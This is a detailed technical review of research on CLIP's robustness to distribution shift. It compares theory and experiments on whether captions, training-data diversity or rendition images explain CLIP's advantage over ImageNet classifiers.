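One in m training images belongs to the pair in question and adds to both weights. Each of the other images adds β² to the core weight, because its caption mentions the feature that the image shows. On average, these images add nothing to the spurious weight, because the two features occur independently in them. So a bare tree behind a wolf strengthens the link between trees in images and trees in captions, but not the link between green and trees.

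If there is no noise and the training data contain every possible combination of features, the caption-trained model classifies all test images correctly when

1 + (m − 1)β² > α²(1 + β)/(1 − β)

With β = 0, this can't hold for any spurious feature stronger than the core feature, however many categories there are. Supervised learning reaches at most 50% + 2/((1 + α²)(1 − β)² − 8). With α = 10 and β = 1/3, which Xue and colleagues use as an illustration, the limit is about 55%.

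For the same values, however, the caption-trained model needs more than 3,584 categories to meet its condition. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, it would misclassify the half of test images whose spurious feature has the wrong sign. Feature sharing can therefore occur and still be too weak to overcome a strong spurious feature.

### What the captions have to mention

Real captions don't describe everything in an image. In the cow example, suppose a caption describes the individual animal with probability π₁ and otherwise only names it. The entry 1 + σ₁² then becomes 1 + π₁σ₁². Accuracy on the unexpected ground falls from 69% to 63% if half the captions describe the animal, and to 50% if none do, since the animal and the ground then have equal weight. Describing the grass in more detail doesn't change the accuracy, because the cow prompt has a 0 for the ground.

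In the example with many categories, captions always mention the feature that defines the image's category, and mention each other feature with probability π. The model is right on all test images if π exceeds

((1 + β)α² − 1 + β) / ((1 − β)β²(m − 1))

and on at most half of them if π is lower. With α = 10, β = 1/3 and 10,000 categories, the threshold is about 0.36. Captions that are merely labels have π = 0, so the advantage over supervised learning vanishes.

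In the cow example, label-only captions still give 50% on the unexpected ground, against 31% for supervised learning. This difference comes from the loss, because supervised learning uses cross-entropy with no limit on the weights, while the captions use a linearised loss with a penalty. A classifier trained on labels with the linearised loss would also weight the animal and the ground equally. Only the further rise from 50% to 69% comes from the detail in the captions. CLIP's actual softmax loss would probably not provide the gain from 31% to 50%, since with label-only captions it amounts to one-hot classification.

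The need for detail may also explain why Fang and colleagues found no benefit from language in their Flickr titles and tags, many of which barely describe what the object looks like.

### Experiments on digits and photographs

Xue and colleagues first tested the theory on the task of separating handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 on coloured backgrounds. In the training data, 99.5% of the lower digits had a shade of blue behind them and 99.5% of the higher digits had a shade of red. The test images had random background colours. The researchers replaced captions with vectors that contained one number for the digit and one for the colour, and they varied how often each number was the exact value rather than the average for its group.

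When the vectors usually specified the exact digit, contrastive training was more accurate than supervised learning on the test images. Its accuracy fell greatly when the vectors were less specific about the digit, but hardly changed when they were less specific about the colour. Supervised learning was the most accurate on images coloured like the training data. These results match the theory, even though the image encoder was a small nonlinear network and the loss was close to CLIP's own.

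The experiments with photographs used COCO and a subset of Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images. The subset contained 296,801 machine-labeled images in 316 ImageNet categories. Xue and colleagues froze CLIP's pretrained encoders and trained a small three-layer network on top, in 11 widths from 16 to 8,192. They trained one version on captions and another on labels. They then compared accuracy on held-out images from the training collection with average accuracy on ImageNet and its five shifted versions.

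On both collections, training with captions gave higher effective robustness than supervised learning. Replacing the captions with labels reduced this advantage. But the caption-trained models were less accurate than the supervised models on the held-out images, and only about as accurate under shift.

Both versions kept CLIP's encoders frozen and started from features that CLIP had already learned from captioned images. The experiment therefore tests which kind of further training makes better use of those features. It can't show that captions produce robust features in the first place.

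In one experiment, the researchers trained whole CLIP models from scratch on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each dataset. They changed the loss to leave out all comparisons between an image and the captions of other images in its category. Robustness fell, as the theory predicts. This is the most direct evidence for intra-class contrasting in real photographs, though it concerns the loss and doesn't compare captions with labels.

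Comparing CLIP with a contrastive model trained without text helps to isolate the contribution of language. According to Xue and colleagues' analysis, a model that contrasts individual images also learns highly varied features and features shared between categories. Training a classifier on its embeddings with labelled images removes the advantage, because that step is supervised learning. In an experiment on Conceptual Captions, such a model was about as robust as a supervised one, and CLIP was more robust than both. In this account, much of the benefit of text comes from using prompts to create a classifier without training on labelled images.

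### Where the assumptions matter

The theorem for supervised learning requires an extreme training set. In its finite version, at least 2,000 of every 2,001 training images must follow the spurious correlation and at least 100 must break it, so the set must contain more than 200,000 images. The spurious feature must also vary very little. Grass may meet this condition, but many backgrounds, such as city streets, vary as much as the objects in front of them. Supervised learning is then less likely to favor the background, and the theorem does not show that it fails.

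The prompts are also idealised, because they represent the average cow of the test distribution and so contain no trace of the grass. If "a photo of a cow" instead meant the average cow of the training data, the prompt would be about (1, 1), and the animal and the ground would have weights of 3 and 2. Accuracy on the unexpected ground would fall from 69% to 63%. If the ground also varied as much as the animals, accuracy would fall to 50%. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (Mehta and Harchaoui, 2025) includes such prompt bias in its theory and measures the effect on simulated and image data.

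Relations between categories play no part in either example. Cows and camels are opposites, and in the larger example all categories are equally similar to one another. In the theory, captions help because they describe differences within a category and name things that belong to other categories. The theory could be entirely right even if it made no difference whether a model placed huskies near malamutes.

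Nor does the theory cover attacks on pixels. Its noise is random and its theorems concern average accuracy on images that nobody has altered.

### Later theory

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allows nonlinear encoders and captions that omit some features or randomly misstate them. It proves that, at the minimum of a loss related to CLIP's, the embeddings depend only on the features that captions state reliably. Richer captions are therefore not always better. For example, if captions never mentioned the ground, the model would learn to ignore it.

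In the linear theory, by contrast, deleting the grass from the captions has no effect, because grass in the images still varies together with cows in the captions. Cai and colleagues use a loss that is lowest only when an image and its caption have identical embeddings, so any influence of the grass on the image embedding would raise the loss. Their result also requires that every combination of features sometimes occurs and that an image fully determines its features. In their simulations with ten features, two of which shifted at test time, leaving well-chosen features out of the captions improved classification under shift, while fuller captions improved predictions on data like the training data.

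In *Contrastive Learning with Data Misalignment*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues prove that contrastive training amplifies the features that images and captions really share and suppresses spurious ones. An earlier version, *Theoretical Guarantees and Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning*, showed that when two nonlinear encoders are trained on mismatched pairs, their embeddings mix features. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, from 2026, analyses transformer-based encoders and finds that rare features make it harder to separate real features from noise. This is a problem for feature sharing, which depends on exceptions such as bare trees. These results do not show whether supervised learning would do worse.

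Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, reached the opposite conclusion from Xue and colleagues. By their analysis, CLIP's objective gives no more protection against spurious features than supervised training does, and their experiments fine-tuning CLIP models on data with artificial spurious features supported this. They also found that a released CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. They selected the photographs using that model's failures, so the size of the drop isn't typical. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes such drops mainly to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar animals. *From What to How* (2025), however, found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, though much worse when a category name was ambiguous or the image contained writing.

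The two theories may disagree less than they seem to. If web captions mostly read "polar bear" and rarely describe the individual bear, Xue and colleagues' formula gives the snow about as much weight as the animal.

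## Released models compared under distribution shift

The debate over CLIP's robustness began in 2021 with a comparison of finished models. OpenAI's zero-shot classifiers lost far less accuracy on shifted test sets than ImageNet classifiers with equal accuracy on ImageNet. This was surprising because researchers had tried for years to achieve such a result with other methods and had mostly failed.

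### Robustness methods before CLIP

A year earlier, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a technique for robustness, such as adversarial training or unusual distortions of the training images. On ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, almost all of these stayed close to the trend for ordinary models. The main exceptions had learned from far more images than ImageNet's 1.28 million, and even their gains were small. On ImageNet-V2, a network that learned 11,000 categories instead of 1,000 had 2.1 points of effective robustness. Several networks that learned from a billion Instagram images had 1.5, and Noisy Student, which used 300 million of Google's images, had 1.1. More data didn't always help, since another network that learned from the same 300 million images had −0.2.

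The gains were larger on ImageNet-R, where models trained on extra data scored up to 29.1 points above the trend. Some models without extra data also did well. One adversarially trained network had 22.7 points of effective robustness and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training made a ResNet-50 worse on ImageNet-R, so this benefit probably depends on the network or the training details.

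Taori and colleagues also tested whether the number of training images mattered. They trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second of the images, and on subsets with 500, 250 or 125 of the categories. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but effective robustness stayed the same.

This is probably because a random subset contains the same mixture of images as the whole. If 1% of the training images are drawings, about 1% of a random quarter are too. The network has fewer examples of everything, so it gets worse at everything, much as a weaker network would. If its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76% to a hypothetical 60%, the trend that Recht and colleagues found would predict a fall from about 64% to 46% on ImageNet-V2. A network whose accuracy fell by that much would still be on the trend line, at a lower point. To rise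 above the line, a network needs training data that help more on the shifted images than on ImageNet.

The experiment covered only ImageNet-V2, the mildest of the shifts, and only training sets smaller than ImageNet. Taori and colleagues suggest that training set size might start to matter once a model's accuracy on ordinary images is close to its maximum.

### The results for zero-shot CLIP

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the five shifted versions of ImageNet and on video frames from ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB. An ordinary ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes on these seven sets as on ImageNet photographs of the same categories. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the seven sets by up to 75%.

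The table compares the best CLIP model with two of the strongest earlier models, Noisy Student and a network trained on Instagram images. The last row is the average over the seven shifted sets.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | Noisy Student | Instagram network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.1% | 80.2% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 47.6% | 59.1% |
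| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 84.9% | 68.4% |
| ObjectNet | 72.3% | 68.5% | 57.8% |
| ImageNet-Vid | 92.3% | 85.1% | 79.0% |
| YouTube-BB | 91.9% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| Average under shift | 79.0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |

CLIP was the most accurate on five of the seven shifted sets, although it was 10 to 12 points less accurate than the other two models on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2 it was less accurate than both, but its 70.1% was above the roughly 64% that Recht and colleagues' trend line predicts for its ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%.

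Part of CLIP's advantage came from using each test set's own category names. YouTube-BB has broad categories such as "person", which ImageNet lacks. To score an ImageNet classifier on it, researchers count predictions of "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person", but the classifier has no class for other people. CLIP can build a new classifier from the word "person". Radford and colleagues found that using each test set's own names raised average effective robustness by 5 points, but that the gain was concentrated in a few sets.

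Using ObjectNet's own category names added 2.3 points, so CLIP would have scored 70.0% there with ImageNet's names. On YouTube-BB, the dataset's own names seem to account for almost all of CLIP's lead. A classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings with ImageNet's labels and names reached only 65.9% on this set, about the same as Noisy Student, and the researchers report that the training itself made no significant difference. Being able to rename categories is a real benefit of language, but it comes from using words at test time and isn't evidence that the image embeddings are more robust.

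This explanation doesn't apply to the results on drawings and other renditions, since ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch use ImageNet's own categories. Radford and colleagues suspected that CLIP did well on ImageNet-R because its training data included a lot of creative content. The Instagram network's results support this. It was trained to predict hashtags from a fixed list, without full captions, yet it was almost as accurate as CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch and more accurate than Noisy Student on both datasets.

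### ImageNet as the reference test

Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy under distribution shift with the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet accuracy. An ImageNet classifier has an advantage on ImageNet's test photographs because it trained on images from the same collection. CLIP lacks this advantage, so its ImageNet accuracy may understate its general ability, which would lower the prediction and make CLIP look more robust than it is.

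In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues showed that the problem is real by changing the reference test. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models that they had trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr images. The CLIP models were more robust on ImageNet-V2 when the reference was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models were more robust when the reference was held-out YFCC images.

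Their solution was to use both reference tests at once. If a₁ and a₂ are a model's accuracies on the two tests, the predicted accuracy a under shift is given by

logit(a) = w₁ logit(a₁) + w₂ logit(a₂) + c

where logit is the log(a / (1 − a)) conversion that Taori and colleagues used, and the constants w₁, w₂ and c come from a regression over many models. The trend is now a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is the distance above the plane.

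Shi and colleagues also applied this to models trained on LAION, an open collection of image-text pairs from the web. They made a second reference test from held-out LAION images, which they labelled automatically by searching the captions for ImageNet category names. The table gives average effective robustness in percentage points for 14 LAION models and 37 ImageNet models.

| Shifted test | LAION models, one reference | LAION models, two references | ImageNet models, one reference | ImageNet models, two references |
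|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | −1.2 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 | −9.5 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 | −7.6 | −0.7 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 | −1.9 | 1.1 |
| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 | −5.1 | 0.0 |

The trend here comes from all the models, including 56 trained on mixtures of the two datasets, whereas Taori and colleagues used only ordinary ImageNet models. The distance between the two groups is therefore more informative than either group's score. That distance was 11 points with one reference and disappeared with two. For the YFCC models, the average fell from 2.6 points to 0.8.

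Adding a second predictor never makes a regression fit its own data worse, so models left out of the regression provide a better check. For released LAION models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, Shi and colleagues found that adding the second predictor reduced average effective robustness from 22.6 points to 1.3, though 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

This correction doesn't change CLIP's accuracy, so a LAION model will still recognise sketches better than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. But the analysis challenges the idea that CLIP has a general ability to cope with unfamiliar images, because on these tests a LAION model does about as well as its accuracy on ImageNet and LAION images together predicts.

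The correction may go too far for sketches and other renditions. LAION contains many drawings, so a test set of LAION images probably partly measures how well a model recognises drawings. Controlling for accuracy on that test set would remove part of the difference that the comparison is supposed to measure. The method assumes that the two reference tests are closer to each other than to the shifted tests, which is more plausible for ObjectNet's photographs than for ImageNet-Sketch. It also requires samples of each model's training data, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it to the original CLIP.

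### Training images that resemble the tests

Another possible explanation for CLIP's results is that it had trained on images like the supposedly unfamiliar ones. Its 400 million training images came from the web and could include many sketches, including some from the test sets.

Radford and colleagues looked for copies of test images in CLIP's training data. Across 35 datasets, a median of 2.2% of the test images had a near-duplicate, and the copies raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any dataset. But this search would miss images that are similar without being copies, such as a different sketch of the same kind of dog. The researchers also doubted that CLIP could handle truly new kinds of images. They found almost no images in the training data that resembled the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection, and CLIP recognised only 88.4% of those digits, while a simple linear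 classifier on the raw pixels reached 92.5%.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the explanation by removing training images similar to the test images and retraining. They measured similarity as the cosine between two images' embeddings in an existing CLIP model. Accuracy was closely related to this similarity. A LAION-trained model classified 35% of sketches correctly when the most similar training image had a cosine of 0.38, and 69% when the training data contained a near-copy.

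The aim was to make LAION no more similar to the test images than ImageNet is. The procedure for ImageNet-Sketch was as follows.

1. Start with about 200 million LAION images, after removing duplicates, and add ImageNet's training photographs with captions such as "a photo of a husky".
2. For each test sketch, find the most similar ImageNet photograph and note its similarity.
3. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than that photograph is.
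4. Train a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

This removed 8.3 million images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would reach about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP's advantage shrank from about 36 points to 31. The same procedure for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images too similar to any of six test sets, accuracy was 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 67.9% on ImageNet-R.

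These results rule out close matches as the main explanation. They don't show that CLIP can recognise drawings without having seen any, because the procedure deletes a drawing only if it is very similar to a test image. A drawing of a dog in another style may remain, along with drawings of cats, chairs and ships.

### Removing drawings altogether

A year later, some of the same researchers removed the whole visual domain in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous. Natural images were mostly photographs, with fine textures intact, and renditions were sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. They then trained classifiers on these and other labelled images to sort the rest of the collection, and set the thresholds so that about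 98% of the images chosen for each group would belong there. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

The researchers used the same classifiers to check the collection after the earlier pruning, which had removed the images closest to all six test sets. At least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 11 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

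Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million image-text pairs. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, such as natural images in ImageNet-R. The table shows average accuracy on five cleaned sets of natural images and seven cleaned sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
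|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions. The strict sorting had also excluded ambiguous images, such as photographs with large drawn elements, but the middle row suggests that their absence didn't cause the loss. When the researchers replaced 13 million natural images with clear renditions, accuracy recovered completely even though the ambiguous images were still missing.

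On most sets of renditions, a model trained on natural images reached about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on an equally large random sample. This loss of accuracy was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues infer that the result would hold for larger collections too, although the original CLIP was trained on seven times as many pairs as they used in their largest experiment. They conclude that CLIP models trained on one visual domain generalise to another about as poorly as ImageNet models do.

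The two studies are compatible. CLIP needs to have seen drawings, but it doesn't need to have seen one very similar to the test sketch. A model that has learned from drawings of cats and photographs of dogs may be able to combine the two to recognise a drawing of a dog. That would resemble the feature sharing in Xue and colleagues' theory, in which a model learns about a category partly from pictures of other things. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, models that had seen more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, which also suggests that the two kinds of image complement each other.

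The study also supports the explanation for why random subsampling has no effect. Models trained on random samples of LAION lay along a single line, above the line for ImageNet models, regardless of sample size. Changing the proportion of renditions moved models to a different line on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

However, drawings in the training data don't explain CLIP's advantage on unfamiliar photographs. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. The advantage might instead come from a greater variety of photographs, the captions or the choice of reference test.

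### Photographs selected for CLIP's mistakes

Researchers designed all the shifted versions of ImageNet before CLIP, to expose weaknesses in ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet-A is the clearest case, because it consists of photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. A model with different weaknesses tends to look robust on such a set even if it makes just as many mistakes elsewhere.

Wang, Lin and colleagues introduced CounterAnimal in 2024, and it reverses this bias. It includes the polar bears that a CLIP model recognised less often on grass than on snow. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the set covers 45 ImageNet animal categories, with photographs from iNaturalist, an application for recording wildlife. Its makers removed poor and ambiguous photographs by hand, then divided the rest into a common group, with each animal in its typical surroundings, and an uncommon group, with it somewhere unusual.

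*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) plots the results for all the CLIP models in the original study, and every one did more than 5 points worse on the uncommon group. The drop therefore isn't limited to the model whose failures guided the selection. It also persisted with better training data. A large model trained on DataComp, a filtered web collection, lost about 10 points, and a still larger one trained on another filtered collection lost about 6.

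The background may not be the main cause. The same paper tested OCCAM, a method that separates the object from its surroundings before classification, and the losses for those two models stayed nearly the same. *Concept Regions Matter* concluded that viewpoint and scale are more to blame than background. It grouped an image's pixels into meaningful regions, masked each region in turn and measured how much the model's answer changed. To separate these causes, it also introduced COVAR, a set of synthetic images that systematically varies viewpoint, scale and background for each category, and tested 18 versions of CLIP on it.

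CounterAnimal shows that CLIP models share weaknesses that the ImageNet variants don't reveal. It can't show whether CLIP is more or less robust than an ImageNet classifier, because its photographs were chosen using a CLIP model's mistakes. A fair comparison would need photographs chosen without using either kind of model.

*From What to How* comes closer to this, though it also began with CLIP's failures. It identified more than 220 cases in which CLIP was confident for the wrong reason, and added 50 misleading cues that other researchers had found in ImageNet. It measured how well models could tell real examples of a category from the misleading images. Larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at this. More detailed prompts also helped, particularly when the misleading feature was text in the image.

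### Harder distortions and newer models

Some older robustness tests are too easy for newer models. ImageNet-C, which applies blur, noise, fog and similar effects to ImageNet photographs, was once a standard test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that blurred and noisy pictures are common on the web, so models trained on web data have already seen them. They designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur online. By one measure of how different two collections are, LAION-C was about 70 units from LAION, while ImageNet-C was 40 units from it.

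The test has 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, and applies each distortion at five strengths. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on it. The table shows results for one, a large vision transformer trained on two billion LAION image-text pairs with CLIP's objective and then on ImageNet's labels. The last column gives its accuracy after further training on images with these distortions.

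| Distortion | Effect on the image | Accuracy | After training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | Patches of other images cover parts of it | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Bent line segments replace it | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping squares, circles and stars cover it | 64.4% | 89.8% |
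| Glitch | Its segments and colours shift sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Alternate squares become lighter or darker | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The same model classified 99.8% of the undistorted photographs correctly. The last column shows that the distorted images still contained enough information for a much higher score.

These results are nevertheless good by human standards. Li and colleagues showed the images to 19 people in a laboratory for 2.5 seconds each. The best model was far more accurate than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard, and about as accurate on the other three, though people outperformed every model on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been much better than models at recognising distorted images. The models made different mistakes from people, which suggests that models and people relied on different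 features.

LAION-C shows that modern vision models can cope with some distortions they have almost certainly never seen. This weakens the view that web training helps only by exposing models to the kinds of images they are later tested on. But the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of language supervision. The web-trained models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, which removes much of CLIP's effective robustness on the older tests. The 58 models also differ in ways other than whether they were trained on captions, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

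### What differs between released models

The best CLIP model and the ResNet-101 that Radford and colleagues compared it with have the same ImageNet accuracy but differ in most other ways. CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images, from a much wider range of sources. It also used a different type of image encoder and a different training objective.

The image encoder alone can have a sizeable effect on robustness to distribution shift, even when models learn from the same captions. *CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) trained several CLIP-style models on the same 12 million captioned images with the same text encoder. One used a standard vision transformer, and another used a version that records the positions of image patches differently. Both averaged 27.3% across 28 zero-shot classification tasks, but on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, the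 standard version averaged 27.1% and the other 31.5%.

The training objective also matters. SLIP adds a second task to CLIP's training: matching two altered copies of the same image, without text. Shi and colleagues evaluated released CLIP and SLIP models trained on the same Flickr collection. With ImageNet as the only reference, average effective robustness was 5.4 points for CLIP and 10.6 for SLIP. With two references, the averages were −1.3 and 3.2. SLIP's extra robustness came from a task that involves no language, although the altered copies may also have made the training images more varied.

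More recent models combine such changes. Shabtay and colleagues note that SigLIP 2 adds a captioning task and image-only tasks to SigLIP's objective, while the MetaCLIP family relies on selecting a more balanced set of training pairs. If SigLIP 2 outperformed a MetaCLIP model on sketches, the cause could be the captioning, the image-only tasks or the choice of training pairs. Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by training models on the same images with and without captions.

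## Training on the same images with labels, captions or neither

When two models learn from the same images, any difference in their robustness must come from the supervision or from other details of the training. Several groups have made such comparisons since 2022, and in most of them captions added little or no robustness to distribution shift. Only some of these studies compared captions with one-hot labels. Others compared captions with training on images alone, which tests whether language improves robustness but not whether one-hot labels reduce it.

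### ImageNet with its Flickr texts

Fang and colleagues recovered the Flickr texts of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, which form a dataset called ImageNet-Captions. The median text is 17 words long. The name of an image's category appears in the tags of 74% of the images, in the titles of 52% and in the descriptions of 29%.

Fang and colleagues trained two models on these images, both with a ResNet-50 image encoder. One was a CLIP model, which learned from the texts. The other was a classifier, which had an extra linear layer and learned from one-hot labels. When trained on all the images, the CLIP model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the classifier reached 48.7%.

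Models with such different accuracies are hard to compare under distribution shift, but Fang and colleagues also trained classifiers on subsets of the images. Training on fewer images should lower accuracy without changing effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues found. The classifiers trained on 30% and 40% of the images come closest to the CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
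|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Captions, all the images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% | 3.0% |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% | 2.8% |

The CLIP model beats both classifiers on ObjectNet and, by 0.2 points, on ImageNet-A. It does worse than both on ImageNet-Sketch, and its scores on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R are closer to the weaker classifier's. If captions made a model more robust, the CLIP model should beat both classifiers more consistently under shift. Fang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model follow roughly the same trend and that neither is nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

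They also replaced the Flickr texts with captions giving only the category name, such as "a photo of a husky". This raised the CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5%, slightly above the ordinary classifier's 48.7%. But the classifier was more accurate under distribution shift, with 21.5% against CLIP's 17.4% on ImageNet-R and 10.8% against 7.5% on ImageNet-Sketch.

Language is unlikely to explain these gaps, because captions of this kind make the contrastive loss nearly the same as the ordinary classification loss. The two models also differed in optimiser, batch size (1,024 against 256) and number of passes through the data (32 against 90). Such differences can apparently shift the results by three or four points, so the experiment can't detect an effect of language smaller than that.

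The real texts lowered accuracy because many of them barely describe the object. Adding more text still helped, raising accuracy from 26.2% with titles alone to 27.8% with titles and descriptions, and to 31.5% with tags as well. When Fang and colleagues put the category name in front of the full text, accuracy rose to only 34.7%, compared with 50.5% for the name alone.

### A pretrained text encoder, prompts and other losses

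Half a million texts may be too few for a text encoder to learn which words are related. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an untrained image encoder and the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million image-text pairs. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 35.6% when they continued training the text encoder and to 38.3% when they froze it, but effective robustness did not improve.

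This result is more direct evidence against the conjecture than the first comparison. The frozen text encoder had already learned relations between words from a far larger collection, and the image encoder learned to match its embeddings. The model became more accurate, but no more robust than its accuracy predicted. However, the image encoder was trained on only half a million images, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if both encoders learned from a large collection.

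Another possible cause of CLIP's robustness is the text it uses at test time. Fang and colleagues ran over a hundred experiments with a trained CLIP model, in which they varied the category names, the number of synonyms and the number of phrasings, and surrounded the names with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate.

A model can gain effective robustness in this way by guessing. The invented trend from earlier predicts 52% on sketches for a model that scores 80% on ImageNet, and 40% for one that scores 70%. Suppose a model that scores exactly 80% and 52% starts to answer at random for one image in eight. Its scores fall to about 70% and 45.5%, which puts it 5.5 points above the trend although it is now worse on both tests. Fang and colleagues found that changing the prompts had much the same effect as mixing in random answers.

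The contrastive loss doesn't seem to be the cause either. SimCLR also uses this kind of loss, training a network to match two altered copies of the same image and tell them apart from copies of other images. Fang and colleagues tested models pretrained on ImageNet without text, using a version of SimCLR and two related methods, SwAV and SimSiam, and found little or no effective robustness. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, did somewhat better for unclear reasons, but was still much less robust than CLIP.

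### Fifteen million Flickr images

Neither kind of model was robust when trained on ImageNet-Captions, so the experiment could show only that captions don't create robustness on that dataset. Fang and colleagues therefore turned to YFCC-15M, a collection of Flickr images. CLIP models trained on these images do rise above the ImageNet trend, and Fang and colleagues tried to get the same robustness with almost no language.

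1. They started from a vision transformer that SimCLR had trained on the 14.8 million images without their texts.
2. They searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet categories and their synonyms, and kept the images whose text matched exactly one category. This gave one-hot labels to 1.69 million images, about 11% of the collection.
3. They fine-tuned the transformer on these images with the usual classification loss.

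The resulting model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift. A CLIP model trained on all the images and texts reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Both models' accuracy under shift was about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy, and their effective robustness was similar. Shi and colleagues' objection to using ImageNet as the only reference applies only weakly here, because both models learned from the same collection.

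The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of one-hot labels, however. The label-trained model learned most of what it did from SimCLR. Without that first stage, the best classifier trained on the matched images reached only 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet. The labels also came from text, although no language model processed it. The result shows that a model can match CLIP's robustness on this collection without learning from full captions.

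Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images are more diverse, and that language contributes indirectly. Web images come with text, so researchers can train on a very diverse collection without paying anyone to label it.

### Labels read from captions

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) compared CLIP-style training with ordinary classification on more collections in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*. They obtained the classification labels by searching captions for category names, much as Fang and colleagues had done, but without their first stage of image-only training. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than the CLIP-style models on LAION and a 12-million-image version of Conceptual Captions, but always less robust on YFCC.

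Choosing images by their captions raised accuracy considerably, even with the same loss function. A CLIP-style model trained on 2 million random YFCC pairs reached 11.9% on ImageNet and 5.4% under distribution shift. One trained on about 2.2 million pairs whose captions matched a category name reached 16.7% and 10.8%. Text can therefore affect robustness by determining which images a model is trained on.

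Most of these models had low accuracy, and Feuer and colleagues doubted that trends among weak models would hold for strong ones. To get stronger models from little data, they assembled CaptionNet, which covers 100 ImageNet categories and has both captions and labels. Its core is 124,000 ImageNet images, over 50,000 of them newly labelled. The table shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of these categories, then average accuracy under four shifts. The classifiers were trained on human labels where these existed and otherwise on labels matched in the captions.

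| Training images | Captions: ordinary | Captions: shifted | Labels: ordinary | Labels: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet core (124,000) | 57.4% | 21.7% | 80.1% | 33.3% |
| Core and LAION (578,000) | 58.3% | 31.7% | 81.1% | 43.8% |
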